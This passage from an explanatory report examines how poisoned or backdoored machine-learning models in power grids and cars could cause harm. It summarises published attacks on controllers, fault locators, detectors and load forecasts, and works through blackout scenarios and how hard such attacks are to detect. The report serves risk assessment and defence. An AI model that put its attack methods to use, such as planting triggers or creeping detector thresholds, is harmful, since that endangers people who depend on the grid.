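For example, suppose a system has one measured quantity, with $A=0.9$ and $B=1$, so a disturbance shrinks on its own to 0.9 of its size at each step. With $\delta=-2$, the poisoned recording describes a system with $A=-1.1$. The engineer therefore chooses $K=1.1$, which would cancel the disturbance completely in that false system. In the real system, it gives $0.9+1.1=2$, so the disturbance doubles at every step and is about a thousand times larger after ten steps.

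The attacker does not need to know $A$, $B$ or the method the engineer will use to find $K$. Some system could have produced the false measurements in response to those commands, so an engineer who checks only whether the recording is internally consistent will find nothing wrong.

The proof applies only if the system is linear, its behaviour does not change over time, and sensors measure every quantity that determines its state. The experiment must also vary the commands enough to reveal how the system works, and the attacker must be able to read the recorded commands and measurements and rewrite the measurements throughout. Changes with $\delta$ below 2 in size may fail, because the engineer may happen to choose a controller that stabilises both systems.

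An engineer who knew anything about the real system might also become suspicious. By the same inequality, if the real system is stable without a controller, the poisoned recording always describes an unstable one. Its measurements grow exponentially, when the engineer would expect them to settle. Digge and colleagues demonstrated the attack on a simulated chemical reactor, with four measured quantities and 15 time steps, and found this exponential growth in the poisoned data. The reactor is unstable without control, so growing measurements would look less strange there than in a plant that settles by itself. The attack also worked with moderate measurement noise.

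Grid operators already have detailed models of their networks, so they could test a new controller on one before using it, and an unstable controller would fail immediately. Burbano and colleagues' cruise-control backdoor avoided this problem by keeping the controller stable in ordinary use. The proof matters most where engineers adopt data-driven control because they have no reliable model. A false recording would also be hardest to notice there.

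### Reinforcement-learning agents

There is little research on poisoning reinforcement-learning agents for power grids. The only example in the 2024 review by Agah and colleagues is the pricing agent that Gunn and colleagues attacked. Such an agent normally improves by changing its parameters $\theta$ in the direction that increases its expected reward $R$:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\nabla R(\theta)$$

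where $\eta$ is the size of each step. The attackers altered the agent's recorded experience so that the estimate of $\nabla R$ pointed the opposite way, and each update then made the agent worse. A pricing agent does not switch lines or start generators, however.

The better-known experiments on agents that do switch lines are test-time attacks. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) attacked winning entries from the Learning to Run a Power Network competition. Their attacker disconnected power lines while the trained agents were running a simulated grid, and reduced the agents' performance by more than 90%. One agent kept a 118-bus grid running for an average of 738 steps before a blackout, but only 55 when lines were disconnected at random.

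That agent failed under random outages, without a clever attacker or any corrupted data. Pan and colleagues then continued its training with an attacker present, after which it performed better both with and without attacks. The training scenarios evidently mattered a great deal, so an intruder who quietly removed the difficult ones might leave the agent fragile, though the paper did not test that. *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021) describes another test-time attack, in which false readings led an agent to misuse a generator and an energy storage unit until a line was overloaded.

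In *UNIDOOR* (2025), reinforcement learning agents trained to balance a pole on a moving cart or drive a car up a hill failed every time their backdoor was active. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) points out that most experiments on such backdoors use video games or simplified control tasks in which the attacker controls everything the agent observes. In a real system, an attacker can usually change only some of the inputs. The paper demonstrated a backdoor on a small wheeled robot that works under this restriction. A grid agent would have the same partial protection, because it would receive readings from many substations and an intruder might control only a few of them.

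### Detectors of attacks, theft and faults

Poisoning a detector does not disturb the grid by itself. It hides something else, such as an intrusion, a thief or a fault, so it does harm only if that other event also happens. Besides the attacks on electricity-theft detectors and bad-measurement checks, Agah and colleagues' review describes two examples:

- One group poisoned a detector of unusual smart-meter readings, both through the readings themselves and through the record of how far they strayed outside the safe range. Each attack made the detector worse, and the group proposed changes to make it more robust.
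- Another attacked a model that uses fast sensors on distribution lines to tell operators whether something has happened on the grid and what kind of event it was.

The attack on bad-measurement checks is the most directly relevant to control rooms. If a utility replaced the usual residual check with a learned detector, an intruder who had poisoned the detector could avoid being caught with cruder forgeries than false data injection normally requires.

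Consider a hypothetical detector that raises an alarm when a reading deviates from its expected value by more than three standard deviations. Normal deviations have a standard deviation of 10, so the threshold is 30. An intruder controls 5% of the readings and keeps them just inside the threshold, half too high and half too low. The next time the utility retrains the detector, the threshold becomes

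$$3\sqrt{0.95\times 10^2+0.05\times 30^2}\approx 35.5$$

If the intruder repeated this at every retraining, the threshold would level off at about 39, because the unaltered readings limit its rise. If the intruder controlled at least one in nine readings, the threshold would keep rising until the detector accepted anything. Frequent retraining is therefore dangerous mainly when an intruder controls a substantial share of the data, or when nobody compares the new threshold with the original one.

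### A backdoor in a fault locator

The most detailed results for a detector are in *Physics-Constrained Backdoor Attacks on Power System Fault Localization* (Bai, Wang and Li, 2022), which tested a model that identifies which power line has a fault. The study simulated short circuits on a standard 68-bus grid, and the model chose between 86 fault locations and "normal". The trigger was a small change in the electrical measurements. Whenever it was present, the backdoored model reported the same line, wherever the fault was.

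Bai and colleagues kept the trigger physically plausible by allowing only changes that satisfied the equations linking voltage, current and power, stayed within the equipment's limits and were consistent with state estimation. They found that the attacker still had plenty of freedom, because the trigger usually had to change only one of the model's inputs. They also considered an attacker who could alter sensor readings but not the model's inputs directly.

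With 10% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 98.4% of the time on average against each of three types of model. Accuracy on clean data fell by 0.04 percentage points in a simple neural network, 1.81 points in a convolutional one and 9.31 points in an older kind of classifier. A developer would probably notice the 9.31-point drop but not the 0.04-point one. *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jean and Kuniyilh, 2026) also reports a successful backdoor in fault detection and location with 10% poisoning.

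The 68-bus test used a small dataset of 1,642 examples. About 1,314 were for training, so 10% poisoning meant about 131 false examples. The remaining 328 or so were for testing and had to cover 87 possible answers, an average of fewer than four examples each. The attacker also had to change the recorded fault locations, which a repair crew would normally confirm when it found the damage.

Bai and colleagues suggest that false locations could lead to cascading failures or blackouts, but they did not simulate what happens after the model gives its output. Conventional protective relays disconnect a faulted line without input from a fault locator, so a false location would more likely send a crew to the wrong place and delay the repair. The attack would be more serious if the backdoor made the model output "normal" during a fault, which the method allows, and operators relied on the model to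 detect faults.

### Test systems and real grids

Apart from load forecasting, the poisoning experiments used simulated data, and none of the main ones used a model that a utility was running.

| Model | Work | Data or test system | What the attacker changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load forecast | Liang and colleagues | Public competition records | Past demand, temperatures or both |
| Load forecast across meters | Husnoo and colleagues | Records from 300 customers | Data or updates of one to three participants in ten |
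| Dispatch | Agah and colleagues | Simulated 200-bus grid, 200 examples | Demand figures, by up to 75% |
| Controller | Digge and colleagues | Simulated chemical reactor | All recorded measurements after the first |
| Fault locator | Bai and colleagues | Simulated 68-bus grid, 1,642 examples | Up to 10% of training examples |

Several groups have poisoned load forecasts and two have put backdoors in fault locators, but the dispatch result and the proof about controllers each come from one paper. No published work appears to have repeated any of these results at the scale of a national or regional grid, whose models can contain thousands of buses. An attack on a larger grid could be harder, because more measurements can be checked against a false one, or easier, because engineers can inspect a smaller share of the data by hand.

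Load forecasting would be the easiest of these to test realistically, because utilities keep records of both their forecasts and the demand that followed. A utility could copy its archive, falsify a small part of the copy, run it through the usual filters, and train a second version of its forecasting model on the result. Engineers would then run both versions on past days, without using the poisoned one to schedule generators, and compare their forecasts with actual demand. They should report the errors on the hottest and coldest evenings separately, and whether each forecast was too high or too low, because a low forecast uses up operating reserve while a high one mostly wastes money.

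## Could a corrupted model cause a large blackout?

A poisoned model could help cause a large blackout, but something else would probably have to go wrong at the same time, such as the failure of a large power plant. Grid operators have several ways to make up for a bad forecast, and as a last resort they can disconnect a small share of customers to keep the power on for the rest. The danger is greater if the model hides a problem from the control room, controls equipment directly or serves many utilities at once.

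### Learned models in grid operation today

ERCOT manages the grid that carries 90% of the electricity used in Texas. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two machine-learning forecasting tools that ERCOT has developed, one for the energy stored in batteries and one for the demand of large customers who can change their consumption quickly. Both forecast up to a week ahead and update every hour.

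| Learned tool | Status at ERCOT in August 2025 | What it does or would do |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of stored battery energy | In use | Informs staff |
| Forecast of large flexible demand | In use | Informs staff |
| Detector of faulty market prices | In development | Flag errors and their causes |
| Faster security-constrained optimal power flow | Potential use | Allow more studies in real time |
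| Language model for emergencies | Potential use | Recommend actions, such as disconnecting customers |

The two tools in use help staff analyse problems, and the paper does not describe either as sending commands to equipment. But if the battery forecast is too high, operators may count on power that will not be there in the evening. The main forecast is an average of seven models, which would dilute a fault in one of them, but false training records could skew all seven in the same direction.

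ERCOT developed the price detector because most price anomalies came from wrong data entering the software that dispatches generators, and some could go undetected for more than six months. Bad data can therefore stay in an operator's systems for a long time, although ERCOT describes the result as faulty prices, not lost power. ERCOT also warns that data nobody used to consider sensitive may need more protection once a model uses it for critical decisions.

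ERCOT says it has been slow to adopt AI, partly because the models' answers are hard to explain. PJM, another large US operator, was at a similar stage. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presents lessons from experiments and says the technology will take time to reach its full potential.

Less is known about how the utilities that deliver power to customers use AI. On September 17, 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days (WXXI News, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, 2026). Utilities are known to use AI to inspect facilities, model outages and serve customers. But the regulators said the actual extent of AI in utility operations "remains unclear" (Walton, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing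 dependency’*, 2026).

Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel have asked for a similar review. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that their petition seeks details of each system, including the level of human oversight and any outside vendors. The public evidence so far suggests that learned models mostly advise people, but it covers too few companies to rule out more direct control elsewhere.

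### An invented shortage of 600 megawatts

Suppose a grid will need 50,000 megawatts at six in the evening, but a poisoned model forecasts 48,000, which is 4% too low. Operators schedule 48,000 megawatts of generation and hold 2,500 in reserve. As demand rises above the forecast, they use 2,000 megawatts of the reserve. If a plant producing 1,100 megawatts then fails, the remaining 500 megawatts of reserve can't cover the loss, and the grid is 600 megawatts short.

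In general, the shortage is

$$S=\max(0,\;E+G-R)$$

where $E$ is the amount by which the forecast is too low, $G$ is the generation lost and $R$ is the reserve. Neither event would cause a shortage alone. With an accurate forecast, 1,400 megawatts of reserve would remain after the plant failed. The forecast can therefore be up to 1,400 megawatts too low, or 2.8% of demand, before losing this plant leaves the grid short.

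Ordinary errors use up part of that margin. In the test by Chen and colleagues on Swiss demand, unattacked models were wrong by 1.5% to 1.7% on average, which would be 750 to 850 megawatts on this grid. If the ordinary error were also an underestimate that evening, poisoning would have to add only 550 to 650 megawatts to use up the rest of the margin.

The example also assumes that the reserve is independent of the forecast. An operator that sizes its reserve from past forecast errors might hold less after a backdoored model had performed well for a year. ERCOT calculates its need for reserve and similar services once a year, and lists machine learning as a possible way to forecast that need. If the reserve model and the load-forecasting model were trained on the same corrupted archive, the operator could underestimate both demand and the reserve needed to cover that error.

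### How operators would usually close the gap

Operators do not wait until six o'clock to compare the forecast with reality. If demand is already 3% above the forecast at noon, they can raise the evening forecast and start another plant. They can also buy power from neighbouring grids, discharge batteries or pay large customers to use less. If these measures provide $A$ megawatts and an updated forecast reduces the error to $E'$, the shortage becomes

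$$S=\max(0,\;E'+G-R-A)$$

If a forecast update cut the error from 2,000 to 1,200 megawatts and operators scheduled generation to match, they would avoid the shortage even without extra supply. A day-ahead forecast that is 4% too low is therefore much less dangerous if it is corrected while there is still time to start another plant. A backdoor that affected only the evening peak would give operators less warning, because the morning's forecasts would look accurate.

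Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, says a one-degree error in the temperature forecast can make its demand forecast wrong by about 100 megawatts, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. If that leaves it short on a very cold or hot day, buying emergency power can cost up to $100,000 an hour, or about $1,000 per megawatt-hour. Customers keep their electricity as long as another supplier has power to sell.

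If nobody does, operators can disconnect some customers in a controlled way. In the invented example, they would have to cut 1.2% of demand, or about one customer in 83 if everyone used the same amount. They could rotate the cuts so no neighbourhood lost power for long. Controlled cuts can be dangerous for people who depend on medical equipment or heating, but they leave the rest of the grid working.

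If operators did nothing, the grid's frequency would fall, because generators slow down when demand exceeds supply. Some equipment, such as motors, uses less power at a lower frequency, which reduces the shortage. Once the reserve is exhausted, the frequency settles lower by roughly

$$\Delta f\approx\frac{f_0}{D}\times\frac{S}{L}$$

where $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $L$ is total demand and $D$ is the percentage by which demand falls for every 1% drop in frequency. With $f_0=60$ hertz, $D=1.5$ and a shortage of 1.2%, the drop is about 0.48 hertz, to 59.52. The frequency may dip lower at first, before the reserve has fully responded.

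Suppose automatic relays start disconnecting customers at 59.3 hertz. The grid would settle just above that point, with little margin for another failure. If $D$ were 1 instead of 1.5, the frequency would fall to 59.28 hertz and the relays would disconnect customers. They usually do this in preset blocks, so they might cut more than the missing 600 megawatts, but that would still be far from a collapse of the whole grid.

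### How a local failure spreads

A large blackout usually requires a cascade, in which each failure makes the next one more likely. Suppose three identical lines carry 1,200 megawatts into a city, and each can safely carry 650. Each line carries 400 megawatts. If one fails, the other two carry 600 each and the city keeps its supply. For $n$ identical lines with a total flow of $F$ and a limit of $C$ each, the N-1 rule requires

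$$\frac{F}{n-1}\le C$$

Now suppose demand in the city is higher than forecast and the three lines carry 1,350 megawatts, or 450 each, which is within their limit. If one fails, the other two must carry 675 each, which is above the limit. If one of those disconnects, the last must carry the full load and will soon disconnect too. The city loses its main supply after a single accidental failure.

Real lines can usually carry an overload for a few minutes, which gives operators time to reduce the flow. Operators should also learn of the danger before the first line fails, because state estimation uses measured flows rather than the forecast. A bad forecast can endanger the grid, but operators can still recover if they see the danger and have time to act. In the blackouts of 2003 and 2025, they either didn't see the danger or didn't have time to act.

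### 2003: operators who could not see the danger

On August 14, 2003, about 50 million people in the northeastern and midwestern United States and Ontario lost power. The US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that the trouble began in northern Ohio. Alarm software at the utility FirstEnergy failed soon after 2:14 p.m., and the utility's operators did not realise this for more than an hour. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected, although none was carrying more than its rated limit.

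The regional coordinator, MISO, could not provide a reliable second check. Its state estimator had stopped producing good results around midday because it lacked correct information about a line that was out of service. An analyst turned off the automatic runs to fix the problem and forgot to turn them back on. Missing information about the status of another line later caused more trouble. The software was fully working again at 4:04, about two minutes before the cascade began to spread beyond Ohio.

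At that point, heavy current and low voltage triggered the relay on another major line, disconnecting it even though there was no fault. The cascade was largely over within about seven minutes. The Task Force concluded that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that line disconnected could have prevented the wider blackout. This was about 2.4% of the 61,800 megawatts that customers eventually lost.

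Nobody attacked the alarm software or the state estimator, and neither failure was due to a learned model. But a poisoned model used for either job could have a similar effect by reporting normal conditions while lines were failing. Operators might find a false report harder to notice than a frozen alarm system, because the software would appear to be working.

The findings also suggest that corrupted software could not easily cause such a blackout alone. Without the tree contacts and the weaknesses in the local grid, the failure of FirstEnergy's alarms might have been only an inconvenience. A second source of information can also help, but only if operators trust it enough to doubt their screens. FirstEnergy's operators received phone calls from other companies about problems on the grid but did not understand their significance in time.

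### 2025: a collapse too fast for people to stop

On April 28, 2025, nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Digital Substation, a trade site, reports that Spain lost 25,638 megawatts and Portugal 5,900 in a cascade that took about 90 seconds. Restoration took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, published the findings of a 49-member expert panel, which blamed a combination of factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and rapid disconnections of generators.

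Balkan Green Energy News' *ENTSO-E publishes final report on 2025 Spain, Portugal blackout* says the weather was mild on the day of the blackout and solar output was similar to that of previous days. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* says the panel identified ineffective voltage control as the key problem. The panel also found that more inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency, would not have kept the grid from collapsing.

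Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Generators can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. If the voltage gets too high, generators may disconnect to protect themselves, and any that were absorbing reactive power stop doing so. The lines that carried their output also become less heavily loaded, which tends to raise the voltage further, and more generators then disconnect. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* says that blackout was the first in continental Europe's connected grid to involve such a cascade.

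Extra reserve like that in the invented example might not have helped, because the initial problem was high voltage, not a shortage of power. A poisoned load forecast is therefore unlikely to cause a blackout like this one, although it could contribute if operators used it to decide which generators should be available for voltage control.

A poisoned model that controlled voltage directly would be more dangerous. ERCOT lists real-time voltage control as a possible use of reinforcement learning in the power industry, but not as one of its own current uses. A poisoned model in that role could move a grid towards the edge of its safe range, or raise the voltage further when it was already rising. In a 90-second cascade, an operator would have almost no chance to work out that the model was wrong and take over. Protection would have to be automatic and use settings or measurements that the attacker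 could not change.

### Causing a blackout and making one worse

In the invented example, the poisoned forecast and the plant failure jointly cause the shortage. The chance of such a coincidence depends on how many large plants the grid has and how long the forecast leaves it exposed. Suppose the grid has 20 plants of this size, each of which fails unexpectedly three times a year. That is 60 failures in 8,760 hours. If the poisoned model leaves the grid exposed for a total of 30 hours during a hot summer, the chance of at least one failure in those hours is

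$$1-e^{-60\times 30/8760}\approx 19\%$$

This assumes that failures are random and equally likely at any time, but extreme heat or cold can make them more likely when demand is highest. However, 19% is only the chance of a 600-megawatt shortage before operators use their other options. The chance of a cascade is much lower, because the rest of the defences would also have to fail. An attacker who wanted a blackout on a particular day could not rely on a plant failing by chance, so they would probably need a second way to disrupt the grid.

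A corrupted model could more easily worsen a blackout than cause one. A poisoned fault locator could delay repairs. A corrupted forecast could also disrupt restoration, when operators reconnect customers to a small and fragile grid. An unexpected 600 megawatts is 1.2% of demand on the full grid, but if operators have restored 3,000 megawatts, the same error is 20% and could bring down the part they have rebuilt.

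This kind of harm might be hard to attribute to poisoning. A storm might cause an outage, for example, and a poisoned model might then extend it from four hours to ten. To detect the model's effect, investigators would need to rerun the event with an uncorrupted model, using the data that operators had at the time.

### One vendor's model in many control rooms

If only one grid's forecast is wrong, its neighbours may have power to spare. In the invented example, 600 megawatts of imports would close the gap. But if four neighbouring grids of the same size use the same vendor's poisoned model, all five forecasts could be 2,000 megawatts too low on the same evening. The region would then need 10,000 megawatts more than forecast, and the operators may have no spare power to sell each other.

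Independent errors partly cancel out. If $n$ grids each have a typical error of $e$, and the errors are independent and equally likely to be high or low, their combined error is typically $e\sqrt{n}$. If all the errors are the same, the total is $ne$. For five grids with errors of 2,000 megawatts, the total is about 4,500 megawatts if the errors are independent and 10,000 if they are the same.

Santee Cooper's plans show how such a dependence could arise. Utility Dive reports that the utility is adopting WeatherNext 2, a learned weather model from Google, to improve its load forecasts. Google is also helping it build a custom forecasting model that accounts for local conditions, such as two large lakes. If other utilities did the same, they would have different load models that all relied on the same weather model. There is no sign that anyone has poisoned WeatherNext 2.

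A shared model might cause different errors at different utilities. Each utility might combine the model's forecast with others, and a false temperature would matter more in a region with a lot of electric heating or air conditioning. More people would also have a chance to notice a widespread error, and one warning could alert all the vendor's customers.

The grid's structure also limits the damage. Texas has only limited connections to its neighbours, so it cannot import much power in an emergency, but a collapse there is also less likely to spread. But if several separate grids used the same corrupted model, it could cause shortages in them at the same time, even if no failure spread from one grid to another.

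World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* says manufacturers' data showed that many small solar inverters disconnected because of high voltage in the Iberian blackout. An inverter converts a solar panel's output into the alternating current that the grid uses. One small inverter hardly matters to a national grid, but thousands disconnecting under the same conditions can have the same effect as losing a power plant. A poisoned model in many small devices could be dangerous for the same reason, even if no single device seemed important enough to guard closely.

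The inquiries in New York and Connecticut could help regulators find such dependencies. Regulators would need to know the suppliers of each AI product a utility uses, not just have a list of its AI systems, and compare the answers across utilities and states. This is because two products with different names may use the same weather service or pre-trained model.

### An exercise with real operators

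A grid operator could test the danger safely on a simulator with no connection to its live controls. Engineers would train a clean forecasting model and a poisoned one, then run both through the same days with the same plant and line failures. The simulator would have to include reserves, relays, imports, controlled disconnections and voltage. A simulator that ignored voltage could not reproduce a collapse like the one in Spain and Portugal, so engineers should check that theirs can reproduce known disturbances before they trust its results.

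Thousands of automatic simulation runs could identify the combinations of events that lead to trouble. Control-room staff would then work through a smaller number of these on a training simulator, without knowing whether the model was corrupted. Without this step, researchers would have to assume how quickly operators notice a bad forecast and whether they are willing to disconnect customers.

Most days would produce no blackout with either model, so engineers would deliberately test more of the difficult ones and weight the results by how often such days occur. If $P(s)$ is the probability of a type of day $s$, the poisoning's effect on the chance of a blackout is

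$$\sum_s P(s)\,\left[P(\text{blackout}\mid s,\text{poisoned})-P(\text{blackout}\mid s,\text{clean})\right]$$

Suppose the poisoned model raised the chance of a blackout by two percentage points on each very hot evening and had no effect on other days. With ten such evenings a year, it would cause about one extra blackout every five years. Engineers should count controlled disconnections separately from uncontrolled collapses and record how much longer restoration took. Otherwise, the test would miss ways a model can make a blackout worse without causing it.

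A second round should include neighbouring operators who receive forecasts from the same poisoned model. NERC could add this scenario to GridEx, the exercise it holds every two years for utilities to practise responding to cyber and physical attacks. Engineers could then give the poisoned model more authority in stages, from a forecast that staff can ignore to direct control of voltage. Regulators could judge how much control a learned model can safely have from the stage at which operators could no longer prevent a collapse.

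## Would an attacker choose poisoning over simpler means?

Most attackers would probably choose simpler means. In the best-documented attacks on power grids, intruders broke into computers and then operated or damaged equipment directly, which works sooner and more predictably than corrupting a model. Someone who wants to cause a crash at a junction can take down the stop sign. Poisoning makes more sense for an attacker who already has access to training data, or who wants a hidden way to cause harm later.

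### How attackers have disrupted power grids

On December 23, 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* describes how the attackers operated circuit breakers remotely, apparently with stolen passwords, and struck all three companies within 30 minutes. They also wiped some computers, probably to slow the recovery. The account relies on staff interviews because the US team could not independently examine the technical evidence.

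The attackers had begun studying the companies' systems about six months earlier, according to the law firm Hunton's summary of a report by NERC's information-sharing centre and the training organisation SANS. The outage lasted less than ten hours. The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) called the outage's overall impact relatively low, since Ukraine had more than 40 million people.

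Just before midnight on December 17, 2016, a Ukrainian transmission substation lost power. This time the attackers used malicious software that could send valid commands to grid equipment, as CISA's *CrashOverride Malware* (2017) explains, so nobody had to operate the breakers by hand. The utility switched to manual operation and began restoring power within 30 minutes, according to Slowik (2018). Dark Reading's *First Malware Designed Solely for Electric Grids Caused 2016 Ukraine Outage* reports that full restoration took about 75 minutes. The security company Dragos judged that the same software, used at several sites at once, could cause outages of hours or perhaps a few days, but not weeks. The US government attributes both attacks to Russian state hackers.

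On December 29, 2025, during a cold spell, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, found that grid operators lost contact with the farms, which kept generating power. Even if all of them had stopped, the national grid would have remained stable. The attackers had also spent months inside the network of a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers, but security software blocked their attempt to destroy data there.

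The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that a Polish minister said the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. This does not necessarily contradict CERT Polska, because many people can lose power locally while the national grid stays stable. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska blamed a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while two security companies had named a different Russian group with moderate confidence. The attacks were part of a wider operation that also stopped a steam turbine at a smaller heating plant, although customers there kept their heat and electricity.

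As far as the official accounts show, none of these attacks involved a machine-learning model. The attackers needed access to networks and knowledge of the equipment, and they got much of that access through weak or stolen passwords.

### Attacks on industrial controllers in 2026

Programmable logic controllers are small industrial computers that run pumps, turbines and other machinery. In April 2026, the FBI and six other US agencies warned that attackers affiliated with Iran were disrupting controllers that owners had left reachable from the internet. The July update of the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists victims in government services, water and energy, some of which lost money or had to interrupt operations.

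The attackers falsified what operators saw on their screens and disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns, so equipment could become unsafe without anyone being warned. At one site, they kept the controller's normal program but added instructions that overrode its safe limits. A poisoned model might produce a similar hidden error, but the attackers did it by editing an ordinary program. The advisory attributes the disruption to changes of this kind, not to a learned model.

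On July 30, CISA (2026) reported a significant increase in attacks on controllers in the water sector, including some that locked operators out. As long as so much equipment is exposed, an attacker who wants disruption has little reason to spend months poisoning a training set.

### Comparing the methods

The ratings below are rough judgements, because nobody has measured all these methods under the same conditions.

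| Method | Access needed | Delay | Control over timing | Chance of discovery | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into grid controls | The operator's network or an exposed controller | Days to months | High | High once equipment stops | One site to several companies |
| Feeding a grid model false live data | The model's inputs | Short, once inside | High | Moderate | Each model that receives the data |
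| Poisoning for general damage | Training data | Until the next retraining | Low | Moderate to high, as accuracy falls | Every copy of the model |
| Planting a backdoor | Training data or a supplied model, plus a way to present the trigger | Until retraining and release | High, if the backdoor still works | Low before use | Every copy, but only where the trigger appears |
| Removing or altering a road sign | The sign | Almost none | High | High | All traffic at one junction |
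| Test-time attack on a sign | The sign, and preferably a similar model to practise on | Time to design it | High | Moderate | Passing cars that have the weakness |
| Breaking into vehicle software | A car, or the maker's update system | Probably weeks or more | High | Moderate | One car to a whole fleet |

For grids, the main difference is that an intruder can see what they are doing, while someone who poisons a load forecast may never learn whether the false records survived filtering. At the smaller Polish plant, the attackers studied the network for 11 days before they stopped the turbine. Finally, they opened the plant's control system, most likely to check the damage, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

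A backdoor can also disappear before the attacker wants to use it. If it has a chance $s$ of surviving each update of the model, and each update is independent, its chance of surviving $k$ updates is

$$P(\text{still working})=s^k$$

If a backdoor has a 95% chance of surviving each monthly update, it has a 54% chance of still working after a year. If the chance of surviving each update is 80%, the chance after a year drops to 7%. The odds are better if the poisoned examples remain in the training archive. An intruder can also lose access, when a company changes its passwords or replaces a device, but usually finds out sooner than an attacker who poisoned the training data.

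An attacker who has to break into a grid's control network to insert the trigger into live readings may then be able to reach the equipment itself. Poisoning saves effort mainly when the attacker can supply the training data or the trigger from outside the network, for example through a weather service.

### Simpler ways to make a car fail

Anyone who can attach a trigger to a stop sign could remove the sign instead. Removing it requires no training data and no knowledge of the car, and it also endangers human drivers. A stored map would protect a car against either attack.

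The backdoor's advantage is that it can be selective. Only cars with the poisoned model misread the stop sign, and human drivers have no reason to report it because they still see a stop sign. That might appeal to someone who wants to discredit one manufacturer. A backdoor could also make a car read a red light as green, which covering the light would not do.

A test-time attack needs no access to training data. Commercial cars have resisted many of the published attacks, but an attacker can buy the same model of car and practise in private. Someone who had planted a backdoor could also test it this way once the poisoned software reached customers, so the lack of feedback is less of a problem than in a grid control room.

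Breaking into a carmaker's update system could cause the most harm, because an intruder might change how every car brakes or steers without needing a trigger. Carmakers can protect updates with digital signatures, which let the car reject software that someone altered after the company approved it. Signatures do not protect against poisoning, because the company itself signs the corrupted model. This is one of the strongest reasons to choose poisoning, but it applies only if the poisoned examples get past the company's checks.

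### Insiders, suppliers and states

Getting access to the data is the hardest part of poisoning, but an insider may already have it. A labeller with a grievance may not know how to break into a network but can easily mislabel pictures, and a manager may take the errors for carelessness. An employee who can change code, however, has more direct options. The intern whom ByteDance accused of interfering with model training had allegedly tampered with code, not data.

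If a supplier hid harmful instructions in ordinary software, a customer's engineers might find them by reading the code. They could not find a backdoor in a trained model this way, because it is spread across many numerical parameters. But a supplier would risk losing its business, so it seems more likely that a state or criminal group would corrupt the supplier's product without its knowledge.

States have shown the patience that poisoning requires. In NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), US agencies assess that unnamed attackers are studying controllers in American plants to prepare for later disruption. This supports the idea that some attackers want a capability they can hold in reserve, but it also shows that they can prepare one in ordinary controllers, without a learned model.

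The closest precedent for quietly corrupting results is sabotage software from 2005. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes how the software altered high-precision calculations while they ran. It was also designed to spread through a facility so that other computers would produce equivalent errors, and checking a result on a second machine would not reveal the problem. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, considers the software almost certainly the work of a state and says the attackers used it against Iran. SecurityWeek reports three engineering programs as possible targets, but researchers have not confirmed them.

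At least one attacker, the one behind fast16, went to great trouble to make engineers trust wrong answers, which a poisoned model could also do. But fast16 changed the calculation software and involved no learned model, so it is good evidence that someone had the motive and weaker evidence that they would choose poisoning.

### What a successful attack would leave behind

Fast16 remained publicly undocumented for about two decades, so the lack of a known poisoning attack on a car or grid does not prove that none has happened. How much it shows depends on how likely investigators would be to recognise one. If attackers poison an average of $\lambda$ models in some period, and each attack independently has a chance $d$ of becoming publicly known, then

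$$P(\text{no known case})\approx e^{-\lambda d}$$

Suppose the average is four attacks. The chance of no known case is about 3% if investigators would recognise and publish 90% of attacks, but 92% if they would recognise and publish only 2%. The lack of known cases would be reassuring at the higher rate but would mean very little at the lower one.

An attacker who poisons a model cannot easily erase all the evidence. The corrupted examples may still be in the developer's archive, along with records of who added them, and every car in the fleet contains a copy of the model. Mislabelled stop signs could pass for mistakes, but not if the same unusual mark appeared on every one. If the backdoor came in a supplier's pre-trained model, however, the developer's archive would contain no poisoned examples.

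Someone still has to suspect the model, and a crash or bad forecast caused by poisoning looks much like an ordinary error. Investigators may stop at the first plausible explanation. That nearly happened at the smaller Polish plant, even though the attackers had stopped a turbine and locked the operators out of its controllers. The company assumed that contractors doing maintenance at the time had made a mistake, so it reported the event only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day.

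The investigation took more than three months. The attackers had damaged the device they used to enter the plant, and the operators had accidentally deleted other logs when restoring the controllers from backups. Investigators could reconstruct the attack only because one router kept its logs after a reset, according to The Record. A company that responds to a strange model error by retraining the model and deleting the old version could destroy evidence in the same way.

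The value of $d$ is probably highest for an attack that causes repeated accidents across a fleet. Waymo's engineers, for example, traced the accidental school-bus fault within weeks. It is lower for a single crash or an expensive forecasting error, and close to zero for a backdoor that nobody has used. The absence of known cases is therefore fairly good evidence that poisoning has not caused a series of disasters, but it is almost no evidence against the existence of unused backdoors.

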